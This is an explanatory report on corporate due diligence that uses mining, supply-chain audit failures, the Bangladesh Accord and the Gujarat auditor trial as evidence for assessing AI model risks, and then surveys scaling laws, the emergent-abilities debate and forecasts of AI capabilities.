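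NomoGaia's rating scale includes two ratings for effects that its assessors cannot predict. Grey means that an effect could be good or bad, depending on events that are too hard to forecast. Black means that the effect is unknown, and the assessors usually treat it as a strong warning. A developer could use both ratings for a model that it has only partly tested. They would improve on the OECD's likelihood column, where a harm with no history tends to score low.

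Honest ratings are of little use to residents who never see the data. Paladin's environmental staff told NomoGaia that they had found in 2012 that mining was affecting the stream below the pit, and that the company had diverted the stream into a lined pond. Paladin did not disclose the finding or the diversion, although NomoGaia had been asking it to release its environmental data since 2009.

### How accurate the forecasts are

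Few researchers have checked how accurate such predictions were. R. C. Buckley published a national audit of Australian environmental assessments in 1991. *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer, describes a sample of 181 impact statements whose predictions were less than 50% accurate. Buckley reported an average accuracy of 44% for numerical predictions that could be tested. This figure measures how close the forecasts came to the results, not how many of them came true. Where the damage was worse than forecast, the average was 33%, roughly what a company would score if it predicted 10 tonnes of pollution and released 30.

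A British audit published in 2000, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, found a higher rate of accuracy. The auditors used site visits, interviews and documents to try to check 865 predictions from 28 projects against what happened. They could check only 488, and judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate, so fewer than half of the original predictions were shown to be right. The two audits also scored accuracy differently, so the higher British figure does not mean that forecasting had improved.

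Both audits start from a list of predictions, so they cannot find a harm that nobody predicted. That is the most important kind of error for a question about unanticipated capabilities. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional body for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, reports that assessments rarely miss an impact altogether but often get its size wrong. If that is right, companies can still use the forecasts to see where they need to take precautions. EIANZ also finds that many predictions are too vague to verify and that report writers tend to hide their uncertainty, partly because they want to appear confident.

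All these figures concern environmental effects. *Human rights impact assessment of business activities*, a 2017 article, reports that its author knew of no study that had systematically tested whether human rights assessments of particular sites work. The case for these assessments rests on individual projects such as Kayelekera.

### Why a mine is easier to predict than a model

Experience at the Olympic Dam mine in South Australia suggests that forecasts can succeed when similar places have already been studied. *A Retrospective View of the Quality of the Fauna Component* (Read, 1994) found, after ten years of wildlife monitoring, that the original assessment had confirmed or predicted over 95% of the amphibian, reptile and bird species recorded at the site. The preliminary field survey had been of little value. The literature review had contributed much more, because other biologists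 had already studied similar country. Predictions about mammals were worse because their populations were sparse and prone to sudden booms.

Mining companies have the same advantage on a larger scale. An ore body does not move, so assessors know which river the waste could reach. Other mines have used the same kinds of crushers and chemicals for decades, which gives assessors a record of spills, evictions and disease to compare with. The effects that assessors failed to predict at Kayelekera usually resulted from how people spent their wages or from changes in world markets, not from the machinery.

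Assessors have much less fixed detail to work from when the project is a digital product. Natour and Davis Pluess mention one whose human rights risks changed while BSR was still assessing it. That was in 2013 or earlier, long before companies were releasing new AI models every few months.

A planned use of AI resembles a proposed mine fairly closely. The hospital group's message sorter has a fixed site and known patients, and other hospitals may have tried something similar. An anticipated capability has no fixed site, and its nearest precedents are earlier models, which may or may not be a good guide. An unanticipated capability has no recognised precedent. The mining record therefore refutes the sceptic's general claim that things not yet built cannot be assessed, but it supports due diligence most strongly for planned uses, less for anticipated capabilities and least for unanticipated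 ones.

### Known dangers at Brumadinho and Juukan Gorge

A correct forecast does not help if the company ignores it. On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste at an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, Brazil, collapsed. The mud buried the mine's offices and canteen and killed 270 people.

The mine's owner, Vale, knew this could happen. The builders had raised the dam in stages on top of the waste, and engineers had long known that such dams can suddenly turn liquid. In 2015 another waste dam in the same state, belonging to a joint venture of Vale and BHP, had collapsed and killed 19 people.

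Vale also had a certificate that the Brumadinho dam was stable. The German firm TÜV SÜD issued it in 2018, even though the technical analysis had found a safety factor of only 1.09 against liquefaction. A factor of 1 means a dam is about to fail, and the recommended minimum was 1.3. The auditors worked for the company that needed the certificate, a conflict of interest that also affects factory audits. AI model testing would have the same conflict if a developer could choose and pay the people who decide whether its model has crossed a danger threshold.

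The damage the mining company Rio Tinto did at Juukan Gorge, in Western Australia, was legal. In 2013 the state government gave it permission to destroy two rock shelters on the land of the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. In a rescue dig the next year, archaeologists found thousands of objects, including a belt of plaited human hair about 4,000 years old, whose DNA linked it to the people who own the land today. The evidence of human presence went back some 46,000 years.

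State law gave the owners no way to use the archaeologists' findings to reopen the 2013 permission. Rio Tinto could still have spared the site, since three of its four designs for the mine avoided the shelters. It chose the fourth, which gave access to more ore, and blasted the shelters on 24 May 2020. Its chief executive and two other senior managers later lost their jobs over the decision.

The permit did not release Rio Tinto from its responsibility under the Guiding Principles, and the company should have reassessed its plan after the dig. An AI developer would face the same choice if researchers found an unexpected ability in a model it had already approved for release. The developer needs a rule written beforehand for when such a finding reopens the decision.

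### Whether courts will review a plan before the harm

France's 2017 *duty of vigilance* law requires very large companies to draw up, publish and carry out a plan to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights, health, safety and the environment. The plan must cover the company's own activities and those of its subsidiaries and established suppliers and subcontractors. The law was intended to let outsiders challenge a plan before people are hurt. Anyone with a sufficient interest can send the company a formal notice and, if it doesn't comply within three months, go to court.

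An early test of France's duty of vigilance law concerned two oil projects run by TotalEnergies in East Africa. Tilenga is an oilfield near Lake Albert in Uganda, with more than 400 planned wells, and EACOP is a pipeline that would carry the oil through Uganda and Tanzania to the coast. In 2019 six French and Ugandan organisations asked a court to order the company to comply with the law and suspend the works, according to Linklaters' *First decision by French courts on Duty of Vigilance Law* (2023). The company had not yet made its final investment decision, so a quick ruling could have come before most of the damage the claimants feared.

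The parties instead argued for two years about which court should hear the case. When the Paris court ruled in February 2023, the claimants wanted changes to the company's 2021 plan, according to the French legal commentary *Devoir de vigilance* (2023). Their formal notice had concerned an earlier plan. The court held that their complaints had changed too much since the notice and declared the case inadmissible. It also considered the issues too complex for urgent proceedings. Several other early vigilance cases failed on procedural grounds that year.

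A company that updates its plan every year is doing what due diligence requires, since the process is supposed to be continuous. But each update can make a pending challenge to the previous plan obsolete. Claimants could face the same problem with frontier developers, which often revise their safety policies.

Construction went ahead, and 27 people living in Uganda and five organisations brought a new suit in June 2023, this time for damages. They allege that the company's plans from 2018 to 2023 failed to identify risks such as flooding and threats to property, food and freedom of opinion. TotalEnergies replies that its plans complied with the law and that no failing in them caused the alleged injuries, according to the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris' *Ordonnance du juge de la mise en état* (2025). The claimants asked for internal documents, including a 2021 study of flooding, minutes of the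 company's human rights committee and records of food aid. *Victory! French court orders disclosure of evidence in Total Uganda case* (2025), a statement by Les Amis de la Terre, one of the claimants, reports that the court ordered the company to hand over documents in September 2025. These documents may help the 27 people prove their losses, although the order came too late to prevent them.

A separate climate case against TotalEnergies got further. On 25 June 2026 the Paris court held that the company's plan was incomplete because it left out the emissions from customers burning its oil and gas. The court gave the company six months to add those emissions and measures to address them, and set the next hearing for 21 January 2027. The claimants had wanted much more, including a 37% cut in oil production by 2030 and a halt to new fossil fuel projects, according to Quell and Corbet (2026),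 in *Paris court gives French oil company TotalEnergies 6 months to tighten its climate policies*.

The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris stopped short of that because judges cannot choose a company's measures for it or impose a target, according to the official summary, *Jugement du 25 juin 2026*. They can check that a plan contains reasonable, concrete measures suited to the risks, and that the company carries them out. French courts will therefore review a plan for future harm, but it took more than six years to get an order to fill a gap in this case.

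The court's reasoning about customers is also narrower than it may look. It counted their emissions because oil that reaches the market will inevitably be burned, releasing a calculable amount of carbon dioxide. Most people who use an AI model will not misuse it, so a claimant could not say that a dangerous capability will inevitably cause a calculable amount of harm.

### When buyers leave: conflict minerals

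Companies further down the supply chain, by contrast, deal with mines that already exist and harm that is well known. Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo have long profited from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. The US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires companies listed in the United States to find out whether these metals in their products come from Congo or its neighbours and, if they might, to report on their due diligence. A phone maker cannot trace a metal once a smelter has mixed ore from many mines, so buyers concentrate on checking smelters, while local schemes tag sacks of ore at the mine.

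Many buyers found it simpler to avoid the region. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights*, Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea (2016) used survey data to compare infant deaths in villages near the targeted mines with those elsewhere, before and after the law. By their most conservative estimate, the law increased infant mortality near the mines by 143%. They found signs that mothers were using less health care for their babies, probably because mining families had lost their income.

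The Guiding Principles address this danger by asking companies to consider the effects of ending a relationship before ending it. A buyer that looked only for links to armed groups would have missed the harm, because it came from the buyers' own decision to stop buying as a precaution. The families who suffered were also several contracts away from these companies, most of which had no local staff to notice.

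## Garment supply chains: familiar harms in places the buyer cannot see

Clothing brands depend on workers several contracts away whom their staff rarely meet. A T-shirt on sale in Hamburg may be sewn in one country from yarn spun in a second and cotton grown in a third, and the brand often owns none of the fields, mills or factories. The harms that occur there are well known. Factory inspectors were already reporting child labour and excessive hours in the nineteenth century. But it is hard for a brand to find out which of its hundreds of suppliers has locked the fire exits. An AI developer has nearly the opposite problem, because it keeps the model on its own computers but may not know which harms to look for.

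### How a brand checks its suppliers

Most brands start with a *code of conduct*, a set of rules on matters such as wages, safety and trade unions that their suppliers must follow. A factory that sews for six brands may have to follow six codes. Auditors visit the factories to check that they comply. The main incentive to comply is the threat of losing orders, according to *Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021), a review of a book by the labour scholar Sarosh Kuruvilla.

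The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible Supply Chains in the Garment and Footwear Sector* (2017) sets out a fuller procedure around these visits. A brand first works out where harm is likely, mostly through desk research. The guidance provides a table of *sector risks*, or harms common throughout the industry, including child labour, forced labour, discrimination, injuries at work, the suppression of unions, wages below the legal minimum or too low to live on, dangerous chemicals, water pollution and bribery. The brand adjusts this list for the countries it buys from, the materials it uses and its own business practices. For example, a company that changes its collection many times a year is more likely to rush its suppliers into forced overtime.

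Next, the brand maps its suppliers. The OECD doesn't prescribe how far up the chain it must go, but the brand should be able to justify where it stopped. If it cannot trace its cotton to a farm, it can look for *choke points*, such as the large traders who handle most of the crop, and check whether they investigate their own sources. Electronics companies do the same with smelters.

Assessors then visit the suppliers that seem most dangerous, and they should visit a new supplier before the brand places an order. The method has to suit the risk. An engineer can inspect a building, but women may talk about sexual harassment only in a group away from the factory. If the assessors find a problem, the supplier agrees to a *corrective action plan* with deadlines. If workers are in immediate danger, the brand should make sure nobody at that site sews for it until the danger is gone. The brand can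 stop buying from a supplier that still refuses to act after warnings.

The OECD also tells brands to look at their own conduct, for instance by counting how many orders they change after placing them, which they can do without visiting suppliers.

If assessors find no excessive overtime in a district where it is common, the OECD advises the brand to reconsider its assessment method. This is good advice, but it only works for harms already known to occur. A developer that tests a model for an ability no model has ever shown, and finds nothing, has no existing rate to compare that result against and so no similar reason to doubt its test.

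### Two buildings that auditors had visited

On 11 September 2012 a fire at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits trapped many of them, as Walsh and Greenhouse (2012) reported in *Factory cleared for safety before deaths*. Three weeks earlier the factory had obtained a certificate under SA8000, a private standard for working conditions that covers safety, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Time line for the Ali Enterprises case*. The Italian company RINA issued the certificate after a subcontractor audited the factory.

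The German discount chain KiK, a major customer, had also followed normal industry practice. In a statement published in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Factory Fire in Karachi*, KiK said that independent auditors had visited four times, the last in December 2011, "until no fire safety findings were left". Aleem Ahmed, who had worked at the factory for five years, told the Clean Clothes Campaign that the fire extinguishers were there only on days when auditors came.

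In 2020 a Karachi court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately. No auditor could have predicted that, but workers need a way out whatever starts a fire. The factory owners' lawyer had relied on the certificate in their defence, according to a press article archived by News Sniffer.

Seven months after the Karachi fire, on 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The building housed five garment factories, and its owner had added floors without proper permission. Two of the factories had been audited under the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), a large industry scheme, and the auditors found no safety risks, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Social audits in the textile industry*. At one of the two, Phantom Apparel, the German inspection company TÜV Rheinland had described the construction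 quality as good, according to *More for show than safety* by the legal campaign group ECCHR.

BSCI's managing director replied that its auditors were not building engineers and could not have detected structural problems, according to FDRA's *Bangladesh Collapse Shows Safety Audit Shortcomings*. That may excuse the auditors but not the brands, which had no other check on the building's structure. The Canadian retailer Loblaw had relied on audits by Bureau Veritas. According to court records that BTW Media describes, nobody had expressly commissioned those audits to assess the structure either. Canadian courts dismissed the victims' proposed claims. The Danish government office that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines faulted one buyer, PWT Group, because it could not show adequate due diligence on its supplier in the building.

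People inside Rana Plaza knew more about the danger than any of the auditors. Large cracks appeared the day before the building collapsed, and an engineer who saw them declared it unsafe. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away the next morning, but garment managers ordered their workers back in. None of the factories had a trade union to support workers who wanted to refuse.

### How often audits are wrong

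Kuruvilla's team at Cornell University spent two years persuading brands, suppliers and other organisations to share confidential records, then analysed 40,458 factory audits from 13 countries. The team reports in *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working* (The Conversation) that about 45% of the audits were based on falsified or otherwise unreliable information. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, the share was over half. If the 45% counts every audit equally, the share in the other 11 countries must have been below 30%.

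The unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones, so a brand that averages the results gets too favourable a picture. In one case, a firm audited the same supplier twice in the same period and reached very different conclusions.

Outsiders cannot repeat the analysis, because the team signed non-disclosure agreements to get the data. The companies that agreed to share their records may also differ from those that refused, so 45% is not a dependable figure for the whole industry. Labor Solutions' *Are audits effective in reducing risks?* reports that the team also found the average number of violations per audit hardly changed between 2011 and 2018. Because so many audits are unreliable, this steady count could hide an improvement or a decline.

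Some factories use crude methods to deceive auditors. *Uncovering Audit Deception* (Broach, 2022) describes a 14-year-old girl at an Indian spinning mill whose supervisors locked her in a room with other teenagers until the auditors had gone. Broach works for Transparentem, a non-profit that found evidence of such deception at nearly 20 factories and mills in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Several of the companies denied it. Workers sometimes take part because they could lose their jobs if the factory fails an audit and loses orders. In China, consultants coach factories on how to pass audits, according to Kuruvilla's book.

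Who pays the auditor also seems to affect how many violations are reported. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, an analysis of nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers, found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid them instead of the buyer. They also reported fewer when their team had audited the supplier before or had less training. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from others in ways the data don't show, so the finding on payment is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

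Brands responded to Rana Plaza partly by ordering more audits. *The audit charade*, by the German women's rights group FEMNET, reports eight or nine parallel audits a month and describes the system as open to manipulation and corruption. An auditor told Human Rights Watch, in *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), that a thorough audit would include meeting workers in the slums where they live, but that the industry doesn't allow time for it.

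### An experiment with auditors the plant could not choose

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested whether different incentives would make auditors more honest. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The audits covered pollution, not working conditions, though Harvard Business School says most of the plants made textiles.

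Half the plants kept the existing system, in which each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An audit could cost less than measuring the pollution properly, which suggests that some auditors never took the measurements. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a random sample of the readings, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

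Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, an organisation that funds evaluations.

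The researchers introduced all the changes together, so they could not say how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to re-measure than harassment or the intimidation of union members. Still, the study is the best evidence that a conflict of interest distorts inspection and that removing it helps.

### The Bangladesh Accord

Three weeks after Rana Plaza collapsed, brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It was a contract that bound the brands, unlike a code of conduct, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises. They did this twice in 2016, and in January 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs to its suppliers' factories.

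The Accord employed its own engineers, so a factory owner could not choose a lenient inspector. It published each factory's inspection reports and repair plans. If an owner refused to make repairs after warnings, every member brand had to stop buying from that factory, so the owner could not switch to another member. The brands also promised to ensure that suppliers could afford the repairs, and to keep their orders from Bangladesh at a similar level for the first two years if this was commercially viable. These promises reduced the risk of a sudden exodus of buyers like the one that impoverished Congolese mining families.

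In the first 1,106 factories, the engineers found about 80,000 safety problems, or roughly 72 per factory, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh Accord reports on factories inspections*. By 2017 the Accord had more than 100 engineers, who returned to each factory every three to four months, as FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update* reported.

The latest detailed figures come from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). The council, which now carries out the inspections, covered 1,773 factories in June 2026 and had recorded 156,325 fire, electrical and structural hazards in them. Its engineers had confirmed repairs to 81%, or about 127,000. Factories reported fixing another 7%, which the engineers still had to check.

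These figures are for repairs, and nobody knows how many lives the repairs saved. The contract, the engineers, the publicity and the threat to orders came at the same time, while Bangladesh's factories were under international scrutiny, so it is unclear from the Accord which of them mattered most. The Gujarat trial does, however, support the case for independent inspectors.

Factory owners complained that they had to pay for repairs while foreign buyers kept pressing for lower prices. Government ministers argued that Bangladesh could inspect its own factories, and in 2018 the High Court ordered the Accord to close its Dhaka office. After a long legal fight, the RMG Sustainability Council took over the Accord's staff and functions on 1 June 2020, according to International Accord's *RSC*. Manufacturers, brands and unions hold equal numbers of seats on the council's board, so factory owners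 now help govern the body that inspects them.

Brands and unions signed a successor agreement, the International Accord, in 2021. The Bangladesh Garment Manufacturers and Exporters Association said that any clauses contradicting Bangladeshi law "must stand as null and void", quoted in The Daily Star's *1,039 RMG units still waiting to be 'fully safe'*. This complaint about sovereignty has some force, since Bangladeshi voters had no say over the Accord's inspectors, but the state's own inspectors had not stopped the owner of Rana Plaza from adding the extra floors.

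The agreement between brands and unions is still legally binding. In September 2026 it covered 248 brands and 2.8 million workers in Bangladesh, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. The Accord now also runs a programme in Pakistan.

An AI developer that hires its own testers is in much the same position as a Gujarat plant under the old system. Independent assessors inside an AI company would resemble the Accord's engineers only if the company could neither replace them nor suppress their findings. This independence matters more for new capabilities than for locked exits, because outsiders have less reason to doubt a clean report on an ability nobody has seen before. The brands also backed the Accord's engineers. Hospitals, banks and other large customers could back AI assessors in the same way by agreeing in advance not to buy a model that fails an inspection.

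### Paying the victims of Rana Plaza

The victims' compensation depended on donations. In November 2013 brands, unions, employers, campaigners and the Bangladeshi government agreed on a scheme to replace lost income, chaired by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The ILO opened a trust fund in January 2014. By the disaster's first anniversary, the fund had received only about $15 million of an estimated $40 million needed, according to UN News' *Bangladesh*. The organisers later set the target at $30 million, based on the claims submitted.

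Because donations fell short, families received their awards in instalments. The Rana Plaza Arrangement, which ran the scheme, records that they had received 40% of their awards by December 2014 and another 30% in April 2015. The fund reached its target that June, and the last 30% followed in July, more than two years after the collapse.

Victims and their families received just over $34 million for lost income, according to the Rana Plaza Arrangement's *The Rana Plaza Donors Trust Fund*. About $18.5 million came from the fund and $3 million from a Bangladeshi government relief fund. The clothing chain Primark paid the remaining $12.5 million directly to 1,154 people connected with its supplier in the building, an average of about $10,800 each.

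TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, concluded from the delay that compensation should not depend on voluntary payments. Rana Plaza was also an easy case in some respects, because everyone knew where and when the harm had happened and most of the victims had worked for one of five employers. If a future AI model harms people, it may be unclear where or when the harm happened, and the victims may have no such connection to each other.

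### What the Accord's engineers were not looking for

In July 2017 a boiler exploded at Multifabs, a factory near Dhaka, and killed 13 people. Private auditors had declared the factory safe, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report alleges "systemic failures of corporate-controlled social auditing"*. The Accord's engineers had inspected it too, but their programme covered fire, electrical and structural safety and left boilers to the government. The Accord began to test boiler inspections only after the explosion, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*.

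The engineers' successors have since inspected 3,128 boilers and found critical defects in 641, about one in five. By June 2026 they had confirmed repairs to 51% of the defective boilers. Another 36% had been shut down temporarily and 13% permanently.

Boiler explosions have been a known danger since the early days of steam, but the Accord's checklist did not include them. If competent engineers can leave out a hazard that old, a list is even less reliable for AI capabilities that nobody has described. A developer's list of capability thresholds has the same limitation, and would not have led anyone to test whether the X-ray model could detect ethnic origin. The OECD notes under its table that the sector's risks are "not limited to the above", but an assessor still has to guess what else to examine.

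Repeated inspections can find hazards that the first one did not. Of the hazards the council has recorded, 60,413, or 39%, were found after the first inspection. Some had probably arisen since, and the first inspectors had probably missed others. Workers can also report dangers that no inspection checklist covers, as those at Rana Plaza could have done if someone with the power to stop work had been listening. The Accord now has a complaints system for such reports. AI developers can also retest models and take reports from users, but only once the model exists, so any earlier warning has to come from forecasting.

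## What can be known about a model's abilities before it is trained

Before an expensive training run, developers can estimate quite accurately how well the finished model will predict the next word of a text. Predicting which tasks it will be able to do is much harder. Developers therefore know something in advance, which bears on the sceptic's fourth premise, that capabilities not yet built give due diligence nothing to work with. That premise is partly a factual claim about how little anyone can know before a model exists.

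### Predicting the training loss

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its *training loss* measures how inaccurate its predictions are. The loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a probability of 50% means a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 10% means a loss of 2.3. Developers average the loss over billions of tokens.

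Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the average loss, N is the number of *parameters* (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.69, because the start of a sentence doesn't always determine how it continues. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, since a larger model can store more patterns, and the term with D shrinks as the training text gets longer. Models tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so each further reduction in loss takes a larger increase in model size or training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with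 a fixed computing budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text.

Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters, was trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99, for Gopher. With roughly the same computing power, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should reach 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94. Hoffmann's team trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

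The exact constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the original fitting program had stopped too early and that rounding had biased the published figures. The published error margins were so narrow that the original team would have needed more than 600,000 experiments to justify them. However, a corrected fit agreed with the original team's other estimates, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the method as widely used.

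A good forecast of the loss reveals little about particular abilities. In the example the loss fell by less than 3%, but Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, which was more than seven percentage points above Gopher's score. The formula does not predict that gain. The loss is an average over all the training text, including recipes, court judgments and football reports, so the few passages that would show whether a model can correct a faulty virus experiment hardly affect it.

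### The dispute over sudden jumps

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, argued that some abilities cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. They called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so a developer could not have used GPT-3's threshold to predict LaMDA's. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites another jump that would have been hard to predict from smaller models: on one benchmark, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

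Experts could also misread why a model fails. In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing. Its developers thought the model's design might be the cause and suggested trying another. Google's PaLM, which was about three times the size and had much the same design, later managed the task.

The following year, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of these jumps to how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets a point only if all five digits are right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*⁵. A model that gets 50% of digits right then scores 3%, one that gets 80% right scores 33%, and one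 that gets 95% right scores 77%. The final scores appear to leap even though accuracy on each digit improved steadily.

When Schaeffer's team counted wrong digits instead, the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappeared. They also gave the small models many more sums and found that these models scored slightly above chance, which the original test had been too short to show. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

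Some jumps in ability seem to remain when performance is measured more finely. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a test on two sets of exam questions, scored by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer rather than as right or wrong. Performance still began to improve only after the training loss had fallen below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes on several continuous measures at once. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, still treats it as contested whether these abilities appear suddenly.

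Who is right matters less for due diligence than one might expect. A person who follows a model's instructions for making a poison will probably fail if one step in five is wrong, so the all-or-nothing score tracks the harm, and it can rise very quickly. Counting correct steps is useful as a warning, because a developer may notice the improvement a model or two before anyone can complete the whole procedure. This works only if somebody has already thought of the procedure and written a test for it.

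### Forecasting test scores

Researchers have since tried to predict scores on particular tasks, with mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on only 18 of them (39%) did performance improve smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend, or got worse as the models improved. The experimental set-up also changed the pattern. On one test of everyday common sense, scores rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a smooth curve in another's, which gave the models a different number of answers to choose from.

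Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) are more optimistic in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They predicted accuracy directly from the computing power used in training, without first predicting the loss. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For each of 12 benchmarks, they fitted a curve to the smaller runs and used it to predict accuracy in runs with up to 6.7 times as much computing power. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest, on school maths problems, was 5.6.

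Those errors are small, but the team fitted the curves only to runs that scored at least five points better than guessing. The method can therefore predict how fast an ability will grow once it has appeared, but not whether a large model will have an ability that every small model lacks, which is what a safety team most wants to know.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns from the training histories of other models to predict a new model's later accuracy from its scores so far. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. A developer could use such a tool halfway through training but not before training starts, because it needs scores from the new model. According to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), most forecasting methods need either a family of models trained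 at several sizes or reasonable scores from many models, and a developer with a new design has neither.

Outsiders seldom know how much computing power a frontier developer has used. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) instead used a model's release date to estimate how highly users would rate it, then used that rating to estimate its score on a test. When they tried the method on past models, the typical error for the best models was about 9.5 percentage points. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, which asks them to fix real software bugs, and 66% of those in Cybench, which comes from professional hacking competitions. The results at the end of 2025 were 80.9% and 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*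 The forecast was 6 points too high for programming and 16 points too low for the more dangerous capability, hacking.

Better data would help predict a model's abilities before it is trained. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) started as an attempt to forecast milestones and became an audit of the evidence. The records seldom linked a model's abilities to the resources used to build it, researchers had revised some of the tests, and many results came from the same few sources.

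### How well people have predicted AI progress

Developers and regulators also ask people for forecasts. Epoch AI's figures come from a survey of 421 people, who predicted AI progress during 2025. In 2022, 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, made longer-range predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the predictions that have come due with what happened. For the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 top forecasters considered when AI would reach certain abilities in biology. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey of 277 experts in August and September, included a question on the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI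 Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the median answer.

| Ability | Forecast | Outcome | Source of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Reached in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Matching a top team of virologists at correcting laboratory experiments | After 2030, according to most | Reached by April 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
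| Hacking competition tasks, end of 2025 | 62% solved | 82% | Epoch AI |
| Fixing real software bugs, end of 2025 | 88% solved | 80.9% | Epoch AI |
| Machine-learning research tasks, end of 2025 (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Epoch AI |
| Solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to | 60% chance by 2040 | September 2026 | Murphy and colleagues |

People forecast fairly well one year ahead on tests that already existed. Epoch AI recruited its respondents mainly through a newsletter and social media, and they followed the subject unusually closely, so the public or a company board might have done worse. Longer-range forecasts mostly put progress too late. The event in the mathematics forecast came in 2026, about a year after the survey. The forecast was not strictly wrong, because a 60% chance by 2040 includes the possibility of 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting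 and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the same bias in an experiment from 2021 to 2023, in which scores on a mathematics test were at the far end of what forecasters had thought possible.

The most serious forecasting error was about virology. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. The experts expected AI to reach that level at least five years later than it did. OpenAI's o3 model, which reached it, answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% in their own specialties, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*.

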